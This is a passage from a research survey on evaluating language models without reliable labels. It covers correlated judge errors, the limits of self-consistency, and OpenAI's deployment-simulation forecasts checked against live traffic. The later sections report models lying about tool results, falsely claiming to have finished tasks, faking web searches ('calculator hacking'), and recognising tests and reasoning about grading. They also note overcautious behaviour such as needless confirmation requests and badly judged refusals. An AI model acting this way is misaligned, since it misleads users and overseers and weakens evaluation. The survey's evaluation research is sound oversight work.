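The 10% in this example is invented, but language models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because errors they shared with it counted as correct.

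Later models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known preferences. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If three judges had 92% accuracy and that correlation, any two of them would agree about 94% of the time. From those agreement rates, the three-judge formula gives an error rate of about 3%, but the true rate is 8%.

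Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a leading model and a smaller open-weight one. But the smaller models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven got 91.5% of the pairs right by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On 300 pairs about safety, the three leading models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, slightly below their average individual accuracy.

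*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine older models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality. Dawid and Skene's method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

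Kohli drew a third of the questions from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. Questions that are hard for everyone could also produce correlated errors, but Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the loss. The three-judge formula fails whenever judges depart together from the labels that would have been assigned, whatever the cause.

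Shared mistakes also turn up outside judging:

- **Law:** in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models in that study was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model managed 90.5%.
- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.
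- **Rough estimation:** *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of about 0.65 between small models' average errors, after limiting the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were no more alike than others. Similar training text could explain this, but so could mistakes in the answer key.

Running one model several times does not produce independent judges either. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their data, a model's ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They then fitted a latent-class model that assumes independent ratings and compared its estimates with human labels in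 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The latent-class model underestimated the judges' total error in all 42, and its 95% intervals for the rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers never contained the true figure.

### Whether the outputs can test the assumption

Calibration, independence and a known kind of shift are assumptions used in place of labels, and unlabelled outputs can only partly test them. Suppose each of the three judges may have different error rates on failures and on acceptable answers. The model then has seven unknowns, which are the failure rate and two error rates for each judge. Three yes/no verdicts can form eight patterns, but their frequencies must add up to 100%, so the outputs give only seven independent numbers. In general, that leaves none to check the fit. A fourth judge would give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and a bad fit would then be evidence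 against independence. A good fit would not rule out the 10% of answers on which every judge makes the same mistake, because the verdicts are the same as when every judge is right.

Analysts can replace independence with a weaker assumption. Zhang and Martinez added a parameter to their model for the correlation between ratings of the same item. On the data with half the answers correct, this raised the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value to 90%, both for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers and for the share of answers that were correct. The new model needs at least five ratings per item instead of three, and it still assumes that the correlation takes a particular form and that the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez could measure the improvement because their benchmark came with human labels.

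Other studies do not provide a standard correction for shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at difficult science questions that at least one of two models answered wrongly, and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. This share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the analyst assumes nothing about how language models' errors depend on each other, the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, regardless of how many models or prompts the analyst uses. To prove this, they suppose that the judges' verdicts follow the same pattern for failures as for acceptable answers. The verdicts then carry no information about which answers are failures, so any failure rate fits them. Also assuming that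 judges flag failures at least as often as acceptable answers doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

Collecting more outputs doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues show that a 95% confidence interval that is valid without further assumptions must run from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time. To narrow the interval, the analyst needs a limit on the judges' error rates from outside the unlabelled data, usually from a labelled sample. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agent behaviour it reads, so an evaluator cannot in general apply rates measured on one agent to another.

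## When correct answers are supplied later, does consistency track error?

Several research teams have computed a consistency score from a model's outputs and then compared it with correct answers or expert judgements. Consistency separates easy tasks from hard ones well, but it is worse at identifying wrong answers within a task. Results conflict on whether it is useful for choosing between models. None of these teams had external failure labels from a system in use.

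### Consistency and individual answers

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 outputs that 53 people collected as an assignment for a graduate computer science course. They put questions to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 50 times each. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For each set of 50 outputs, Ding recorded the share that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct.

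Higher agreement went with more correct answers, but the relation was fairly weak. A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Ding's correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The full-size GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation. Its answers agreed at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. It was wrong in 52% of GPQA cases overall, so trusting only its most consistent answers would have helped very little. Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% in high-agreement cases.

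These are old models, and the students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore reran 48 GPQA questions on recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% against 82%), although both models got 48% of the questions right. In a small check on newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 was also more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate. But for Sonnet, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, so the relation is not always as weak as it was for GPT-4.1.

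Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording or translating it or reordering the options, and scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1. The counts below include the same questions many times, under different alterations.

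| Agreement score | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Low agreement was a useful warning, since low-agreement answers were wrong almost six times as often as high-agreement ones. Even so, 60% of all errors were high-agreement answers, because there were nearly nine times as many of them. Discarding the low-agreement answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because in 78% of the high-agreement errors the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

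The housing assistant could easily follow this pattern. Its 80 disagreeing pairs contain 80 errors, assuming the rewordings are sound. If both answers were wrong in 5% of the 920 matching pairs, those pairs would contain another 92 errors, and a caseworker who read only the disagreeing pairs would find fewer than half of all the errors.

Agreement can still save computing time. In a simulation on the course data, Ding stopped sampling once the outputs agreed and got the same error rate with 60% fewer outputs.

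### How repeated mistakes defeat the score

Consistency is most informative when a model's wrong answers to a question vary from one attempt to the next. This is more likely when there are many possible answers, which may partly explain why agreement worked better on AIME than on GPQA. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Ding's data to see how much of the agreement on wrong answers could come from a model's tendency to give particular wrong answers to each question. This tendency would reproduce 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

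A model may also repeat an answer because of its position among the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same option regardless of order on only 35% of the questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the original agreement came from a preference for a letter, which rerunning the questions with the options in the same order could not reveal.

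Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which reduces errors but can make the remaining ones more repetitive. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests this with Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark, the match rate rose from 38% to 51%. Because the model was also wrong less often, reasoning had little net effect on how much a majority vote helped.

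Althoubi cites 2025 work by Tan and colleagues on a method that detects errors by looking for variation between outputs. When an error varied between runs, the method had an 88% chance of rating it as more suspicious than a correct answer. When the model repeated the same error every time, the chance was 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that agreement also fails to track correctness for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

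*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports an extreme case. Riasat gave three models a table of gene statistics from DESeq2, a standard analysis program, and asked them to select genes by stated rules. The correct selection followed from the table. Riasat ran each task ten times and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of genes they share divided by the number that appear in either. The table below shows the results for selecting 20 genes near the threshold of statistical significance.

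| Model | Overlap between its own runs | Overlap with the correct list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Two lists of 20 genes with an overlap of 0.14 share about five genes. All three models were perfectly repeatable, so a score based on reruns would not distinguish the one that was entirely right from the one that was entirely wrong. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and invented names recurred across runs.

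Riasat also compared two wordings of a ranking task. Claude's lists were identical, while Gemini's had an overlap of 0.08. A stability score based on this comparison would have put Claude first, even though Claude had found none of the correct genes in the earlier task. The comparison is imperfect because one wording stressed statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so a good answer might change between them. The experiment also used only one dataset, and a statistical rule defined its correct genes, which may not be the ones that matter biologically.

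### Does high accuracy make a model ready for use?

The relation looks much stronger in Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, which compares whole tasks. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest dataset involved judging whether a film review was positive, and the hardest contained graduate-level science questions. They ran each question 24 times per model, varying the wording, worked examples, added random characters and the model's randomness setting. They called a model robust on a question only if all 24 outputs matched.

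Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across combinations of model and dataset. On film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave 24 matching outputs for 81% to 94% of the questions. If their errors had fallen at random, that share would have been 33% to 54%. These results are good evidence that models tend to be inconsistent on tasks where their accuracy is low. However, average accuracy ranged from 45% on the hardest dataset to 97% on the easiest, and a strong correlation is more likely across such a wide range of difficulty than within one task.

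Ashury-Tahan and colleagues go further, arguing that robustness will emerge as models master a task, that researchers may therefore need to study it less, and that models are already "suitable for deployment" on older benchmark tasks. These conclusions hold only if high accuracy ensures robustness and robustness on a benchmark carries over to actual use.

Their own results cast doubt on the first assumption. On a yes/no reading test of 100 questions, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, were both about 94% accurate. But the larger model was robust, meaning it never changed its answer, on 78 questions, and the smaller one on only 56. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

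In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models with randomness switched off. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly but averaged 89.7% across the different wordings, so its error rate rose from 6% to about 10% on a task it had apparently mastered. Across all four benchmarks, average accuracy usually moved by no more than five percentage points, but models gave conflicting results on up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions.

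Faulty rewordings could explain part of the drop on GSM8K. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that both asked exactly the same thing 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

High robustness does not imply high accuracy either. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed an earlier benchmark that includes questions about financial tables. Of the 14 models tested on these questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy, 4%, and the highest robustness score, 63%. The benchmark measures robustness by how little a model's marks vary, so a model that fails every version of every question gets the maximum robustness score.

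The second assumption, that robustness carries over to real-world use, remains untested because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected no data from deployed systems. An answer key cannot test it either. Even if consistency predicted whether each benchmark answer was correct, someone would still have to show that wrong benchmark answers correlate with failures in use. For example, a company that wants a model to sort customer complaints would learn little about the model's failure rate on that task from its results on film reviews.

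### Choosing between models

Suppose the housing office has two assistants to choose from. Should it expect the more consistent one to make fewer mistakes?

Forecasting offers a natural test because events eventually supply the correct answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasting systems built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One check required the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. If a system gives 60% to each of two opposite outcomes, someone can bet against both forecasts and profit whatever happens. The size of that guaranteed profit was one of the paper's two measures of inconsistency.

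They then calculated each system's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the question set and the inconsistency measure.

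The individual checks varied widely, with correlations from −0.36 to 0.92. One of the best used conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B)

Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.69 to 0.92. The check closest to the housing team's test compared forecasts for reworded questions. Its correlations were about 0.6 on prediction-market questions but only 0.13 to 0.24 on questions generated from news articles.

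This is favourable evidence for consistency scores, since an evaluator can compute them long before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. But error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated less strongly with the Brier scores (0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions). The main weakness is that they tested few systems and excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%.

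Consistency may also stop tracking accuracy once developers try to improve it. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts did better on the targeted checks but did not reliably become more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, warn that simply forcing forecasts to be consistent can make them less accurate. They instead trained a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each one. This improved the Brier score of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 by 9.3% and reduced its inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

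Simple checks also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on both consistency checks, so the checks provide little basis for ranking them.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a relation in the opposite direction in medicine. Their consistency score measures whether a model agrees with its own earlier work, not whether it repeats an answer. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to answer the new question. They averaged twelve such tests after correcting each for chance:

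corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a yes/no test, where chance agreement is 50%, an observed agreement of 75% becomes 0.5.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared this score with each model's tendency to repeat 215 mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in AI responses to realistic patient scenarios. In one scenario, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness. The model focused on anxiety and advised emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared, while the clinicians wanted urgent safety instructions first. Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts and calculated the share of each concept's mistakes that each model repeated. If a mistake involved several concepts, they divided its weight between them so that it counted only once.

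Differences in medical knowledge could distort the comparison, so the analysis controlled for each model's accuracy on exam questions about the same concept. At equal exam accuracy, more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. A consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with an estimated increase of about 12% in the odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

This result is fragile. The relation appears only between models, and the analysis's 440 combinations of model and concept come from no more than ten models. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on it (p = 0.66). The relation between models also lost statistical significance when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of the twelve tests (p = 0.236). In that test, a model deliberately gives incomplete reasoning and counts as consistent if it later recognises that the reasoning is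 incomplete.

The researchers also say they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to answer "yes". A model that approves whatever it has written would look consistent on many of the tests, and that habit might also lead it to overlook missing safety advice. The study is a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone, but it does not show that making a model more consistent would cause it to make more mistakes.

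The clinicians' judgements are closer to external failure labels than an exam key is, because the clinicians assessed specific advice and the harm it could cause. But the scenarios were test cases and the 215 mistakes were selected, so a model that repeats 30% of those mistakes does not necessarily give bad advice to 30% of patients.

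## How well do pre-release tests predict misbehaviour in live traffic?

Grading a model's test answers with an answer key or a panel of clinicians doesn't show how the model behaves once the public uses it. OpenAI can read many of its users' conversations, so its researchers made predictions about new models and checked them against live traffic. They usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. But their forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave were no better overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as the old one. This comparison also lacks external failure labels, because a judge model supplied the labels both before and after release.

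### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with a model that OpenAI has not yet released. The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
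2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a judge model mark each reply against a list of categories. The share of replies it flags in a category is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the judge's instructions.
5. After release, apply the same judge and instructions to a sample of the new model's live replies.

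Step 5 gives the production rate, which is how often the behaviour occurs in the released model's live traffic. If the housing office already had an assistant and wanted to replace it, it could do the same by testing the new assistant on the old one's saved conversations.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from four models that reason before answering (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They used GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting as the judge, and checked GPT-5.4's conversations for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of deception or shirking, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

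### The direction of change

OpenAI's published safety reports, called system cards, already included a test set named Challenging Prompts. It contains real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. Across three launches (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), this gives 27 cases in which both methods predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

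In 13 of those cases, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of such changes.

The gap looks smaller in the case-by-case results that Williams and colleagues published. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the test set predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, Challenging Prompts is right in seven out of ten cases and the other method in nine. Nine of the original 13 cases also come from simulations that the researchers ran after the launches.

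When the production rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance. Small changes matter less, but a developer does not know before release which changes will be small.

Challenging Prompts is the closest thing in the study to an ordinary safety benchmark, but its scores poorly predict how common a behaviour is in live traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, while the judge flagged 0.063% of its live replies for harassment, a rate more than 300 times lower. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, yet the judge flagged about 11 of every 100,000 live replies in that category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that error rates on these deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

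### The size of the rates

A forecast of 15 per 100,000 replies is equally far off, in relative terms, if the true rate is 10 or 22.5. The study therefore measures error as a ratio:

multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and launch, forecasts and production rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

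That correlation is largely due to the wide range of rates across categories, since some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others for every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates have a correlation of roughly 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and roughly 0.87 with GPT-5.2's production rates, used unchanged as a forecast. Six of the 20 categories show how the two approaches differ. The figures are flagged replies per 100,000.

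| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, an increase nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it tripled, so the forecast was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current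 form.

The formal comparison scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of flagged replies. Challenging Prompts needed an extra step because a score on hard prompts is not a production rate. For each category, a line fitted to three earlier models' test scores and production rates was used to convert GPT-5.4's test score into a predicted rate. A developer without past production rates could not make this conversion.

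They publicly registered two sets of forecasts. They filed the first on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed the second on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation did better, and the probability (p) of an overall advantage at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good.

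| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecasts were made before the release, and they did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The p-value for the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. No version of the forecasts beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

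A few common behaviours largely determine that last result, because the scoring rule gives them more weight. Excluding false statements of fact would put the simulation ahead of GPT-5.2's rates overall, while excluding lying about tools would put it much further behind. The simulation also did better where rates changed more, because a predecessor's rates already predict a similar model well. It had the lower multiplicative error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less.

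The automated search for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success, in a retrospective test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later simulation of that launch showed that the search would have found it. The researchers discovered nothing new in GPT-5.4's live traffic, and conclude from this that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about three of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that at most ten new types existed and that the search catches any type that occurs at least ten times in the sample. Rediscovering one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for the second assumption. OpenAI puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

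### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because conversations with the model have changed, or because the simulation does not reproduce the live model's conditions. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulation twice, once on old conversations with GPT-5.2 and once on conversations with GPT-5.4.

Suppose GPT-5.4 shows some behaviour at a rate of 20 per 100,000 in production. Replaying its own conversations gives 10. The model and conversations are the same, so the simulated conditions account for the twofold underestimate. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead gives a forecast of 15. The change of conversations raises the estimate by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate because two larger errors partly offset each other.

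In the actual data, the simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If the simulation had reproduced live conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But all the launches were updates within one model family, and a release that adds a new tool or attracts new users could change the conversations much more.

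In the typical category, the flagged rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Changes in user behaviour could have caused this variation, but so could OpenAI's adjustments to its models' standing instructions during the same weeks. A single production rate is therefore an average over one sampling period, which lasted two weeks for GPT-5.4 and about three months for GPT-5.

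OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts for new models but has not checked all of them against live traffic. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains a set from April. In July, OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 card that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's production rates because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime. The April card forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5, while the July card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The July card also found no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the gap probably comes from changes in measurement, category definitions or traffic.

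The July card includes a check that a developer can make before a launch. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through the same model and compared the result with its live traffic. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but chance alone could not explain the error in several of the misaligned-behaviour categories.

### Models that recognise a test

One argument for using real conversations is that models often recognise artificial ones. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural evaluations.

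Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of testing in three ways, using transcripts from the model. First, they gave each transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. Second, a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its behaviour. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

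| Measure | Live traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The traditional tests included competition mathematics, programming tasks, and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or cheat. They were often recognisable as tests from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". The model misclassified 5% of live transcripts, some of which came from users who were informally testing it or asking for help with homework.

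The first measure shows whether a model can identify a test when asked, which doesn't establish that it reasoned about being tested while it worked, let alone that it changed its behaviour. On AIME, the mathematics competition, the model classified 99.9% of transcripts as tests, but its reasoning mentioned grading or oversight in only 1.5%. There is more reason for concern about alignment tests, where metagaming appeared in 62% of transcripts from the deception scenarios and 76% of those from the cheating tasks. The monitors also rated metagaming as affecting the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated traffic.

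Replaying real conversations seems to remove most of these cues. This makes a forecast more credible, but it can still be inaccurate. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the developer hopes to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had little information. The rate rose to 49.5% when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access, close to the 50% expected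 if the two continuations were indistinguishable. OpenAI reports a rate of 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they might be able to use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic.

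*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The typical error for the three models above was again within about a factor of three, but the range that covered 95% of individual forecasts included errors as large as about 11-fold.

Williams and colleagues also ranked the models within each category, once by production rate and once by WildChat rate. This is a more demanding test than the overall correlation, which can be high simply because some behaviours are always more common than others. The average rank correlation was 0.57. WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could therefore learn something about which model misbehaves more, though it would often be wrong about a particular pair.

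Predictions based on WildChat were least accurate for six categories involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. A few extreme cases probably dominate that figure, since they report an average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so a model has few chances to misuse a tool in them. The public data are therefore least useful for predicting misbehaviour by the most autonomous systems.

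In a final experiment, Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything in each reply was misaligned, without a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs.

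This is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception or resisting oversight, while WildChat consists largely of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. A model's behaviour in everyday conversations may reflect how safe it is in general, including when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case both methods measure general quality and neither provides much evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

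The two explanations have very different implications for predicting serious failures, but a correlation between two tests is not enough to tell which is right. The experiment also did not include production rates for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias.

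### What the live measurements confirmed

The study comes closer to measuring predictive validity than any comparison with an answer key, because it tests forecasts against behaviour in use. But it relies on a judge model to identify misbehaviour. If the forecast is 20 flagged replies per 100,000 and the production rate is also 20, the match shows only that the judge flagged live replies as often as simulated ones, not that 20 replies were failures.

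In the earlier example, the housing assistant did not account for a rule change and gave full-time students the wrong answer in 3,000 of 10,000 queries. If the judge does not account for the change either, it accepts those answers both in the simulation and after launch. The forecast and measured failure rates are then both 0%, while the true rate is 30%.

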